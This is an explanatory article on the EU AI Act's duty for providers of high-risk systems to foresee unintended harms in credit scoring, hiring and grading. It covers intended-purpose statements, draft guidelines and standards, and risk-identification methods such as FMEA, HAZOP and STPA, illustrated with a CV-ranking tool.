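# Foreseeable Unintended Outcomes of High-Risk AI: How Providers Identify Unfair Pricing, Hiring and Grading from a System's Intended Purpose

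## What the law asks providers to foresee

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose to people. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must document the unintended harms those systems could foreseeably cause. Suppose a bank buys a model to score applicants for personal loans and uses the scores to set interest rates. The model predicts defaults about as well as the provider promised, the software has no faults, and the loan officers follow the manual. One of the model's inputs is the number of years an applicant has worked without a break. Women who took time out to raise children score lower on it, so women pay more on average than men who repay just as reliably. Neither the bank nor the provider intended this, but the provider could have foreseen it by asking who tends to have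 gaps in their work history.

The women themselves have little chance of noticing, because each sees only her own interest rate. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview explains that the law is needed partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged. The supplier, however, can compare thousands of scores before release.

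### Three provisions, one list

*Annex IV*, in the European Commission's online text, sets out what the technical documentation of a high-risk system must contain. Point 3 requires detailed information on "the foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risks" affecting health and safety, fundamental rights and discrimination, "in view of the intended purpose". On its own, "unintended outcomes" could cover any side effect, even a welcome one, but the surrounding words make it more sensible to read the phrase as outcomes that affect people's safety and rights. Point 3 also requires accuracy figures for the particular groups on whom the provider means the system to be used, and point 2(g) requires the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". Documentation that reported one accuracy figure for all loan applicants would probably not meet these requirements.

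Annex IV governs the record, and Article 9, on risk management, governs the search for the risks that go into it. The European Commission's consolidated *Article 9* describes risk management as a continuous process throughout the system's life. Article 9(2)(a) requires the provider to identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. The word "reasonably" limits how hard the provider has to look. The provider then estimates and evaluates the risks, adds any that emerge from data gathered after release, and adopts measures against them. Article 9(3) limits these duties to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design and development, or by supplying adequate technical information. The bank's problem easily qualifies because the supplier could drop or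 reshape the employment input, but a general shortage of affordable credit in a poor region would not, because no change to a scoring model would fix it.

Providers must pass their findings on to the buyer in the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, these instructions must describe "any known or foreseeable circumstance" that may lead to the risks covered by Article 9 and, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups.

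Article 9 refers to risks, Annex IV to outcomes and sources of risk, and Article 13 to circumstances. In the bank's case, the risk is that women pay more than comparable men, and the source is the employment input. One circumstance that warrants a warning is an applicant pool with many parents returning to work. A provider can meet all three duties from a single risk catalogue, a document that lists each possible harm, how it could arise and what the provider does about it. The term "risk catalogue" does not come from the Act.

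### Risk, hazard and harm

*Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines several of the terms used so far. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. In the example, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that built its own model and put it into service under its own name would be both. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a small surcharge that thousands of borrowers are nearly certain to pay can matter as much as a rare loan refusal that causes a family to lose its home.

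Article 9(5) also uses the word "hazard", but the Act does not define "hazard", "harm" or "hazardous situation". Product-safety engineers have long had settled meanings for all three. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an unguarded blade. A hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people are exposed to the hazard, as when a worker reaches past the blade to clear a jam, and harm is the injury. In lending, the hazard is an input that penalises career breaks, the hazardous situation begins when the bank uses that input to score real applicants, and the harm is the higher price or the refused loan.

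Separating them is useful because a provider can intervene at more than one point. It can remove the input, or it can keep the input and have a loan officer review applicants with career breaks, which leaves the hazard in place but exposes fewer people to it. The risk that remains after these measures is called residual risk. Article 9(5) requires the provider to judge it acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but gives no figure for what counts as acceptable.

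The women's higher price may or may not be unlawful discrimination, because a disparity, meaning a measured difference in outcomes or errors between groups, sometimes has a lawful justification. The disparity belongs in the provider's analysis either way, because the provider cannot rule out discrimination without examining it.

### Unintended outcomes, misuse and malfunction

Readers new to the Act often confuse three ways a system can harm someone. The bank's model can illustrate each.

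| | How people use the model | How the model behaves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable unintended outcome | For its intended purpose | As designed | Women with career breaks pay more for loans |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Outside its intended purpose, in a predictable way | As designed | A manager shortlists job applicants by their loan scores |
| Malfunction | For its intended purpose | Not as designed | After an update the model reads monthly income as annual income |

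The line between intended use and misuse depends on what the provider has told its customers. Article 3 defines the intended purpose by the instructions for use, the sales and promotional material and the technical documentation. If the brochure recommends the loan score for vetting tenants, that is an intended use, and the provider cannot call it misuse. Misuse is reasonably foreseeable when it may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

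The Act treats misuse a little differently from intended use. The duty to identify risks in Article 9(2)(a) covers only intended use. Misuse appears in point (b), which requires the provider to estimate and evaluate risks, and in Article 13, which requires it to warn the deployer. Because point (d) ties protective measures to the risks identified under point (a), a literal reader could conclude that a provider must evaluate misuse and warn about it but need not design against it. That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 9(5), which calls for eliminating or reducing the risks "identified and evaluated" under all of paragraph 2. It is safer to list foreseeable misuse in the same catalogue as the risks of intended use and mark it as misuse.

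The Act does not define "malfunction". The word appears in the definition of a serious incident, which covers "an incident or malfunctioning" that leads, among other things, to a breach of Union law protecting fundamental rights. Because of the "or", a discriminatory score can count as a serious incident even if nothing broke. Predictable malfunctions during ordinary use are also risks under Article 9(2)(a), so they belong in the catalogue too. A provider finds them by looking for faults, but that search will not reveal the women's surcharge, because the bank's model performs well under the Act's definition of performance, which is a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose.

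### Which systems the duties cover

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. For systems outside regulated products such as lifts or medical devices, the place to look is *Annex III*, a list of uses under eight headings. The uses that concern pricing, hiring and grading are these:

- **Credit and insurance.** Point 5(b) covers systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance.
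- **Employment.** Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, including targeted job advertisements, the filtering of applications and the evaluation of candidates. Point 4(b) extends to people already in work: decisions on terms, promotion and dismissal, the allocation of tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and the monitoring and evaluation of performance.
- **Education.** Point 3(b) covers the evaluation of learning outcomes, which takes in exam marking as well as software that steers a student's further learning by the results. Neighbouring points cover admissions, the level of education a person can access, and the detection of cheating in tests.

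Annex III mentions pricing only once, in its entry on life and health insurance. It does not list motor or home insurance, air fares, personalised supermarket discounts or most other retail prices, even if an algorithm sets them unfairly. Other laws may apply to these prices, but providers of the systems that set them do not have to prepare the Annex IV technical documentation.

The bank's model therefore falls within the Act because it produces a score, and the price only follows from that score. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples for both financial entries. A credit agency's scoring system is covered even when another company uses the scores, for example to decide on a tenancy or a phone contract. Personalised marketing offers fall outside if the classification behind them plays no part in assessing creditworthiness. Simulations of how customers would react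 to new prices may also fall outside if they are distinct from the scoring system. The examples do not settle whether a separate tool that only converts finished scores into interest rates is covered. In insurance, claims handling is out of scope, as is product design that does not price individual cases.

The fraud exception applies to credit scoring. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) deal with insurance separately, and the law firm William Fry, discussing the draft guidelines in *High risk AI in financial services*, points out that the insurance entry has no equivalent exception. An insurer's pricing system that also flags suspected fraud stays high-risk, unless fraud detection is properly a separate system with its own purpose.

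Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it has little influence on a decision, as with a tool that only translates an application. This exemption will rarely apply here. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *High risk AI systems* that a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, and that profiling means the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's economic situation or performance at work. Scoring borrowers and ranking job candidates closely fit that definition.

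### When the duties begin

Providers of Annex III systems were originally due to comply from 2 August 2026. A few weeks before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the deadline to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The legislators postponed compliance because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

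According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. If it applies none, point 7 of Annex IV requires it to describe in detail the solution it adopted instead, so a provider preparing its file today has to justify its own method for finding harms.

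The postponement did not change the substance of these requirements. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows no edits to Annex III or to point 3 of Annex IV, and the amending regulation does not amend Article 9 or 13. It does let small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger companies, supply the Annex IV information in simplified form, on a template that the Commission must draw up.

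A grace period matters more in practice. The new rules will cover a model of system lawfully placed on the market before they start to apply only if its design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender could therefore keep using a 2027 scorecard for years without anyone having written down its foreseeable unintended outcomes.

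Providers of credit, hiring and grading systems normally check their own documentation before release, without an outside reviewer. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones currently involve an independent assessment body. Supervisory authorities can inspect the documentation later, and under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain it through those authorities when their work requires it.

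### From purpose to catalogue

The provider first states the system's intended purpose: who will use it, on whom, and for what decision. From that statement, it lists possible harms and traces each one to a hazard. It then tests the system against metrics and thresholds that Article 9(8) requires it to define beforehand, and compares results between groups. If the comparison needs data on, for example, ethnic origin or health, the new Article 4a permits the provider to process such data exceptionally and under strict safeguards. After testing, the provider removes harms too remote to count as reasonably foreseeable and those that neither design nor technical information could reduce, and records why it removed each one. It enters the remaining harms in the catalogue, and from there in the Annex IV file and the instructions for use. After release, it revises the list whenever experience with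 the system, or a change to its design or purpose, reveals a harm that it had missed or misjudged.

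## Writing the intended purpose

A provider must look for risks that arise when people use the system for its intended purpose, so how it describes that purpose partly determines how much it has to check. If the supplier of the bank's credit model writes that the model scores salaried applicants for personal loans, it must look for harms to those applicants. If it leaves out the word "salaried", it must also look for harms to freelancers, pensioners and students, whose income rarely comes as a monthly payslip.

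The description of the intended purpose also affects testing. Article 10 of the Act requires the provider's data to suit the people and setting the system is intended for, so a group the provider leaves out of the description will tend to be missing from the data and the test results too.

### Brochures count as well as manuals

Under Article 3(12), the instructions for use, the technical documentation and the provider's sales materials and statements together define the intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. The Act does not rank these sources, so careless claims in an advertisement still count even if the manual is carefully written.

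Suppose the manual for a hiring tool limits it to ranking applications for warehouse jobs, but a sales manager at a trade fair shows customers how it can also pick team leaders from their existing staff. The word "statements" is broad enough to include that demonstration, and Annex III lists promotion decisions separately from hiring. The tool's intended purpose is now wider than the one the provider's engineers tested, so the provider's risk catalogue has to include harms to existing employees, such as part-time workers who have had less time to build up the kind of record the tool scores highly.

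Mistakes like this are easy to make in a company where different people write different documents. In its guide to technical documentation, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), the Spanish AI supervisor AESIA gives the example of a provider whose system decides on grants of aid. The AI developers write the section on the system's design, and the risk managers write the section on unwanted results. This division is sensible, but neither team writes the advertisements. Someone therefore needs to compare the sales pages, tender responses and demonstration scripts with the technical file before the risk managers start work, and again whenever the sales team finds a new kind of customer.

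### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released on 19 May, give the most detailed official reading of Article 3(12). They mainly cover whether a system is high-risk, but the Commission notes that the intended purpose also matters for assessing whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, including risk management. The Commission wants providers to state a system's scope unambiguously, and to describe each context if they intend the system for more than one.

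If a provider presents a system as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. For example, an "assistant for every document in your office" can read CVs, so on this view its provider may well have put a hiring tool on the market. Terms of service that ban using the system for hiring will not help if the product page shows a recruiter comparing candidates with it. Providers must describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all their materials.

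DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The law firm expects some providers to struggle to rebut the presumption, because many suppliers of general-purpose AI openly promote their products for recruitment and other human resources work.

The Commission's reading is open to challenge because it repeats the Act's distinction between intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but two paragraphs later uses foreseeability to help decide what falls inside the purpose. A provider could argue in court that a use it never mentioned is misuse at most. That argument is weaker when the provider's description sets no limits, because it is then hard to show that any use falls outside the purpose.

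The Commission does not appear to have adopted final guidelines as of early December 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) does not mention adoption in its account of the 18 November meeting with member states. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded forecast a final text by the end of the year, but there is no formal timetable, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

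### What a usable statement contains

AESIA tells providers to state clearly and concisely the use for which they designed the system, the context of use and the conditions of use. Point 2(b) of Annex IV requires further details elsewhere in the technical file, including what the system optimises and what output to expect. Anyone looking for harms needs these details at the start, so it makes sense to put them in the purpose statement as well. A usable statement covers:

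- the decision that the system supports, such as whom to invite to an interview or what grade to award;
- the people affected, including smaller groups whom the system will assess only occasionally;
- the inputs, where they come from and in what language;
- the output, and what a score or label actually measures or predicts;
- who acts on the output, what that person sees first, and whether they can overrule it;
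- the setting, including the country, the type of organisation, the number of cases and any other software involved;
- the excluded uses, with a reason for each.

Providers are most likely to be vague about the system's output. A score labelled "suitability" might predict whether an applicant will pass the interview, please a manager or stay for a year. The harms a provider should look for depend on which of these the score predicts, because managers may rate some groups unfairly and people may leave a job because of illness or harassment.

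Providers may also disagree with their customers about how much the purpose includes. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a dispute over two facial recognition systems that a vendor offers for airport border control. One is faster and much more expensive. The authorities regard the context of use as part of the purpose, and because passengers have to queue anyway, they conclude that the two systems are the same for the intended use. The vendor disagrees. Ferrario recommends more precise and testable descriptions of the intended purpose. A provider could test its draft statement by giving it to two colleagues with a list of ten possible uses and checking whether they agree on which ones it covers.

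### A CV-ranking tool, described twice

Imagine that a provider describes its product in one sentence:

> The system helps employers find the best talent faster.

A reader can infer that the tool might treat some groups unfairly, but that is true of any hiring tool. An experienced analyst might add that such tools often penalise career breaks, but could infer little else from the sentence. The sentence also does not limit the provider's legal responsibility, because "talent" could include job applicants, freelancers and staff seeking promotion.

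Here is a full statement for the same tool:

> The system ranks applications for warehouse and delivery jobs at large employers in Germany, to help recruiters decide whom to invite to an interview. A typical vacancy attracts 200 applications. The applicants are adults, including people who trained abroad and people returning to work after a break. The system reads each applicant's CV and their answers to questions about driving licences and availability for shifts, all in German. It does not use names, photographs or dates of birth. It uses the records of former employees to give each applicant a score from 0 to 100, which predicts whether they would stay in the job for at least a year. A recruiter reads the 30 highest-ranked applications and can choose whether to open the others. Employers must not use the system for apprenticeships, because the provider has no data on school leavers. They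 also must not use it for promotion, pay or dismissal, because the score does not measure performance at work.

The details suggest specific harms:

| Detail in the full statement | Harm to investigate |
|---|---|
| The score predicts whether someone will stay for a year | Past employees who left because of pregnancy, illness or harassment lower the scores of similar applicants |
| The tool asks about availability for shifts | Parents, carers and people who observe a weekly day of rest rank lower, even for jobs with flexible hours |
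| One tool ranks both warehouse and delivery applicants | People who cannot drive because of a disability lose points for warehouse jobs that involve no driving |
| Applicants write in German | People with limited written German rank lower for jobs that require little writing |
| Some applicants trained abroad | The tool undervalues qualifications that rarely appear in the former employees' records |
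| The tool does not use dates of birth | Graduation years and length of experience still reveal an applicant's approximate age |

An input such as a graduation year is called a proxy when it carries information about a protected characteristic, in this case age.

The number of applications a recruiter reads matters as much as any of the inputs. Suppose 40 of the 200 applicants are returning after a career break. If the tool ranked them like everyone else, about six would be among the 30 the recruiter reads. If it deducts a few points for the break and four of those six fall below the cut-off, the recruiter will read only two of their applications. A small average difference in scores can therefore cut the group's chances of an interview by two-thirds. The provider can only anticipate this if it knows that recruiters usually stop at 30.

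These harms are only possibilities until the provider tests for them. The full statement also removes some harms from the list. The provider does not have to analyse how the tool would rank school leavers for apprenticeships as an intended use. If employers are likely to use it that way anyway, that use belongs in the catalogue as foreseeable misuse.

### Narrowing the purpose to shorten the catalogue

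Since exclusions shorten the list, a provider may be tempted to exclude whatever would be difficult to test or fix. Some exclusions are honest and useful. For example, a provider that has only German CVs should not offer its tool to employers in Poland. An exclusion becomes a problem when the provider expects customers to use the system that way anyway.

The Act and the draft guidelines work well against attempts to avoid the high-risk category. A provider might call its ranking tool a "CV organiser", but the technical documentation is part of the evidence for the intended purpose and must describe the output. If the output is a score for each candidate, the label will not be convincing. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft guidelines, human involvement, such as a recruiter's, does not change a system's classification, and the Commission would assess several AI systems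 as one if they jointly influence a decision about an individual. A provider therefore could not avoid the category by selling the scoring and the sorting as separate modules.

A provider may accept that its tool is high-risk but describe its use too narrowly, which is harder to prevent. For example, the provider could write that the tool is unsuitable for applicants with career breaks. An employer with 200 applications would have to read every CV to follow that instruction, which is the work it bought the tool to avoid, so in practice it will use the tool to rank everyone. If the provider advertises that the tool can handle every application, this contradicts the exclusion, and under Article 3(12) an authority could conclude that applicants with career breaks are within the intended purpose. If the advertisements don't address this, the authority has less evidence, but it could still argue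 that the provider should have foreseen the misuse, evaluated the risk and warned employers about it.

Article 25 helps less than one might expect. Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on a provider's obligations in three situations:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- it substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
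- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The third situation does not apply to an employer that ignores the exclusion, because the CV-ranking tool was high-risk from the start. The second probably does not apply either, unless the employer alters the tool itself. The employer would breach its duty to follow the instructions for use, but it would not clearly become a provider with its own catalogue. Applicants with career breaks could therefore face a harm that neither company has properly analysed.

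Later evidence can expose the mismatch. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an authority investigating a complaint can compare it with old advertisements and sales records. Some deployers must also describe how they will use a system in a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is inviting comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027, and that deployers will have to send the results to the supervisory authority. The assessments are mandatory for public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt, so authorities will often lack this evidence for hiring tools.

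A provider that wants an exclusion to withstand scrutiny should build it into the product where possible. For example, if a tool is unsuitable for apprenticeships, the provider can block it from ranking applicants for vacancies that the employer has marked as apprenticeships. If the software cannot enforce a limit, the provider should check whether an ordinary customer could realistically comply with it. If most could not, the provider is safer treating the excluded use as intended and analysing it fully.

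### When someone uses a general-purpose model for hiring or grading

A large language model can rank CVs in the morning and mark essays in the afternoon without any change to the software. Which company has to write the purpose statement and the catalogue depends on how the supplier has presented its product and what its customers do with it. These are four common cases:

| Situation | Likely provider of the high-risk system |
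|---|---|
| A software company builds a CV-ranking product on a language model and sells it under its own name | The software company |
| A supplier advertises its chat assistant for shortlisting candidates, and an employer uses it that way | The supplier |
| A supplier markets its assistant for any office task without consistent limits, and an employer ranks CVs with it | The supplier, if the Commission's draft reading is correct |
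| A supplier excludes grading consistently in all its materials, and an exam board marks scripts with the assistant anyway | The exam board |

The third case is the most uncertain. DLA Piper reasons that the user of a multi-purpose system determines its specific use, and so may take on the provider's obligations under Article 25. But that rule applies only if the system was not already high-risk. If the Commission is right that marketing the assistant without limits on its use makes it high-risk from the outset, the employer has not changed the assistant's purpose and remains a deployer. If a court rejected that reading, the employer could turn out to be the provider without having prepared any of the documentation. Until this is settled, an employer would be wise to get the supplier's position in writing before using the assistant to rank anyone.

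In the fourth case, the exam board would find it hard to do a provider's job. Article 25(2) normally requires the original supplier to give the new provider the necessary information and technical access, unless the supplier has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The exclusion that makes the exam board the provider can therefore also free the supplier from having to help it. The board can still test the assistant on old scripts and compare the marks of different groups of students, but it may be unable to find out why the marks differ.

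Article 25(1) also sets no minimum amount of use for changing a system's purpose. An exam board that marks thousands of scripts with a general assistant has surely changed the assistant's purpose, but it is unclear whether a teacher who pastes in one essay and asks for a grade has done the same. The teacher would normally be acting under the school's authority, which could make the school the provider. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines that will explain in more detail when Article 25 applies. Until they are published, a school can reduce the uncertainty by telling its teachers whether they may use general assistants for grading, and for which pieces of work.

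## Methods for listing possible harms

Two careful readers of the warehouse tool's purpose statement will probably find different possible harms, and neither can tell what both have missed. A provider therefore needs a procedure that makes its staff consider parts of the system and groups of people they would otherwise overlook. At this stage the provider wants a long list of possible harms, which it can test and shorten later.

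Article 9 of the Act requires providers to identify risks but does not prescribe a method. A draft European standard and a Spanish guide each offer a sequence of steps. Engineers in other industries have developed techniques for working out what could go wrong at each step.

### The draft European standard

The draft standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is likely to become the main reference. CEN and CENELEC are European standards bodies, and they wrote the draft at the European Commission's request to support the Act. The full text is for sale, but a free sample contains the table of contents, the introduction and many of the definitions. The contents page divides risk identification into four parts, in this order:

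1. the intended purpose;
2. reasonably foreseeable misuse;
3. the characteristics of the system that relate to risks;
4. hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations.

The sample shows these headings but not the requirements under them. The term "risk scenario" appears between "hazard" and "hazardous situation", which suggests it means the chain of events connecting the two.

The warehouse tool's relevant characteristics include its training data, which come from former employees, and the recruiters' habit of reading only the top 30 applications. One hazard is that people who left because of illness count as unreliable in the data. In the risk scenario, someone with a similar work history applies and the model gives them a low score. The hazardous situation arises when a recruiter uses the ranking to fill a real vacancy, and the harm is that a suitable applicant never gets an interview.

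The definitions also affect what belongs on the list. In the fuller sample at iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, "harm" includes interference with fundamental rights, whether or not the person is aware of it. If the higher loan price interferes with women's right to equal treatment, it counts as harm even though no borrower can see what the others pay. A provider following the draft therefore could not drop a possible harm just because nobody was likely to complain.

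The draft's definition of a vulnerable group includes people in temporary circumstances, such as job loss or migration, and people whose livelihood depends on a system's decisions. Many warehouse job applicants fit at least one of these descriptions.

The standard is not yet final. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the drafters finished their text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. The enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, began on 7 May 2026. The Finnish body, SFS (2026), accepted comments until 9 July. The German body, DIN, scheduled a public enquiry from 11 September to 11 November (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

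That date could change. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets the two bodies skip the final vote on an AI standard after a positive enquiry and leave any comments for the next version. This saves time, but the first version may then contain problems that commenters have already pointed out.

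A positive result is not certain either. ETUC reports that the draft standard on quality management attracted 1,288 comments and did not win enough votes at its enquiry. It later succeeded, and on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that its reference had appeared in the EU's Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Until the Official Journal also cites the risk management standard, following that standard gives providers no presumption that they comply with the Act. The same committee is developing a separate checklist for AI risk management, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

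### AESIA's guide and its promotion example

The risk management guide that AESIA (2025), the Spanish supervisor, published in December 2025 is free and complete, though not binding. A provider following it works through these steps:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Describe the system's context, including the fundamental rights it could affect.
3. List the system's components.
4. Identify the threats to each component and the weaknesses they could exploit.
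5. Record the resulting risks, then score them for probability and impact.

The annexes help fill in the list. One contains 51 common components, from training data to processors. Another takes rights from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and gives examples of how AI systems could violate them. A third describes eight types of risk, including lack of transparency, a high level of automation and hardware faults, and then lists other sources.

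AESIA's risk guide illustrates the method with a system that helps an employer decide whom to promote. A companion guide (AESIA, 2025) adds that the system's proposal also helps set the pay in the new position. The risk guide's example begins with a malicious outsider who contaminates the training data, so that the system makes discriminatory recommendations. AESIA suggests a tool that detects altered data as a control.

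Data tampering is possible, but it is a misleading place to start because accurate data can also lead to unfair outcomes. If nobody has tampered with the data and they accurately record ten years in which managers rarely promoted part-time staff, a tool that looks for tampering would find nothing wrong, and the system could go on recommending full-time staff.

The method itself has the same weakness. AESIA describes threats as affecting the system first and people as a result, and the provider scores the impact "on the component". If a harm arises while every component works properly, the provider has no obvious place to record it. The list of components includes nine kinds of people and organisations, such as data scientists, cloud providers and end users, but not the employees whom the system assesses.

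AESIA partly corrects this later. Its table of risks attributes discrimination to training data that contain too many or too few people from a particular group, a cause that needs no attacker. But the guide then shows how to treat a different risk, the disclosure of employees' personal data, which access controls reduce from 12 points to 4. It gives discrimination 9 points and leaves the treatment to an accompanying spreadsheet. The table also omits the effect on pay, which a provider could have identified from the description of the system's purpose.

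The annex on fundamental rights is a better source of harms from ordinary use. AESIA describes a court case about an algorithm that scored absences much the same whether workers had no good reason or were on strike, ill or caring for their children. The court found discrimination, although the algorithm had followed the company's instructions. Another example is a video interview system that gives low scores to applicants with a speech disability.

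A provider can keep AESIA's inventory of components and add a question to each line asking who would be worse off if that component worked exactly as designed.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for decades, especially in aircraft and car manufacturing. A team divides a system into parts or steps and asks how each could fail, what would cause the failure and what would happen as a result. In the traditional version, the team rates each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number.

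Here are three lines from a possible worksheet for the warehouse tool, with invented ratings:

| Step | Failure | Effect | Severity × frequency × difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the CV | The software misreads dates in a two-column layout | The applicant appears to have a long gap in employment and gets a low score | 7 × 4 × 8 = 224 |
| Record availability | The form loses an answer when the connection drops | The applicant appears unable to work evenings | 7 × 3 × 5 = 105 |
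| Calculate the scores | The server crashes | The recruiter waits an hour for the ranking | 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 |

The provider's staff are most likely to hear about the server crash, but it matters least. The misread dates are more serious because the tool still produces a plausible score, so nobody has a reason to check it. They could also affect some groups more than others, for example if two-column CVs are common in the countries where some applicants trained.

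Multiplying the ratings can rank a moderate harm above a grave one. A harm rated 9 for severity and 2 on the other two scales scores 36, while a harm rated 4 on all three scores 64. A team that starts with the highest scores would deal with the moderate harm first, so it should also look at severity separately.

FMEA has a bigger limitation for unfair outcomes, because teams use it to look for failures, and a model can produce unfair outcomes while working as designed. Suppose the model correctly predicts that parents of young children leave warehouse jobs sooner on average, and ranks them lower. It has done what the provider designed it to do. The team could define the model's function more strictly, as predicting who will stay without putting parents at an unjustified disadvantage. The lower ranking would then count as a failure, but the team would have had to think of parents before starting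 the analysis.

### Guide words

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to find dangerous conditions in industrial plants. A team combines a fixed set of guide words, such as "no" and "reverse", with a flow, such as liquid in a pipe. "No flow" might mean a blocked pipe, and "reverse flow" a failed valve. Working through the words makes the team consider deviations that nobody had thought of beforehand.

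In a scoring system, information takes the place of the liquid:

| Guide word | Applied to | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| No | The score | The tool cannot score a photographed CV, so the recruiter never sees the application |
| More | The number of applications | A vacancy attracts 2,000 applications instead of 200, but the recruiter still reads 30, so even a small deduction excludes someone |
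| Part of | The answers about shifts | The form records that an applicant cannot work on Saturdays, but has no space to add that they can work on Sundays |
| As well as | The text of the CV | Voluntary work for a disability charity or a mosque reveals something about the applicant's health or religion as well as their experience |
| Other than | The score | The score reflects how badly one depot treated its staff, rather than how long the applicant would stay elsewhere |
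| Late | A change in working conditions | The employer introduces flexible shifts, but the model still penalises applicants who could not have worked the old ones |

Several of these harms involve no technical fault, so they might not appear on an FMEA worksheet. The guide word "other than" is especially useful for scores because it prompts analysts to ask what the number actually measures. Someone who has worked in a depot can probably answer that better than a programmer.

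HAZOP takes a lot of time, because six kinds of information and ten guide words produce 60 combinations, many of which make no sense. The technique is also designed to find departures from what the designers intended. Favouring people who will stay for a year may itself disadvantage those with caring responsibilities or poor health, but no guide word directly prompts the team to question that intention, so they have to discuss the system's purpose separately.

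### Analysing control and feedback

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) begins with the outcomes that a team wants to prevent. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their *STPA Handbook*, describe four steps:

1. Name the unacceptable losses and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, and what feedback each of them receives.
3. Ask how each control action could lead to one of those states.
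4. Work out why that might happen.

For the warehouse tool, one loss is that suitable people miss out on work because of a disability, their ethnic origin or another protected characteristic. This could happen if recruiters regularly fail to see suitable applicants from one group. STPA specialists would call that state a "hazard", but in the draft standard's terms it is closer to a "hazardous situation".

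The diagram includes the provider, which trains and updates the model, and the employer, which decides how many applications recruiters must read. It also includes the recruiters, who decide which applications to open and whom to invite.

In step 3, the team considers four ways each action could go wrong: someone may fail to take it when necessary, take it when they should not, take it at the wrong time, or stop too soon or continue too long. A recruiter who stops after 30 applications may be stopping too soon. A provider may be wrong to update the model with data about recent recruits, at least without other data.

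The feedback arrows in the diagram show why that update is risky. The provider learns how long each recruit stayed, but not how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. Suppose the tool wrongly gives low scores to people who trained abroad. The employer then hires few of them, so the next set of training data contains few examples that could correct the error. The updated model may still look accurate, because the provider checks it against people whom the previous version ranked highly.

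In this scenario no component breaks, no outsider interferes and the recruiters follow the instructions, so FMEA and AESIA's attacker example would probably both miss the harm. The diagram also suggests a remedy. For every vacancy, recruiters could open a few randomly chosen applications from below the cut-off and invite the suitable applicants, which would give the employer and the provider some of the missing feedback.

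The drawback is that STPA requires the provider to know how its customers work. If the provider has never watched a recruiter use the ranking, it will have to guess at much of the diagram.

### Learning from earlier incidents

A provider can also look for harms that similar systems have caused. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect public reports, largely from the news media. These reports matter legally because Article 9 covers "known" risks as well as reasonably foreseeable ones.

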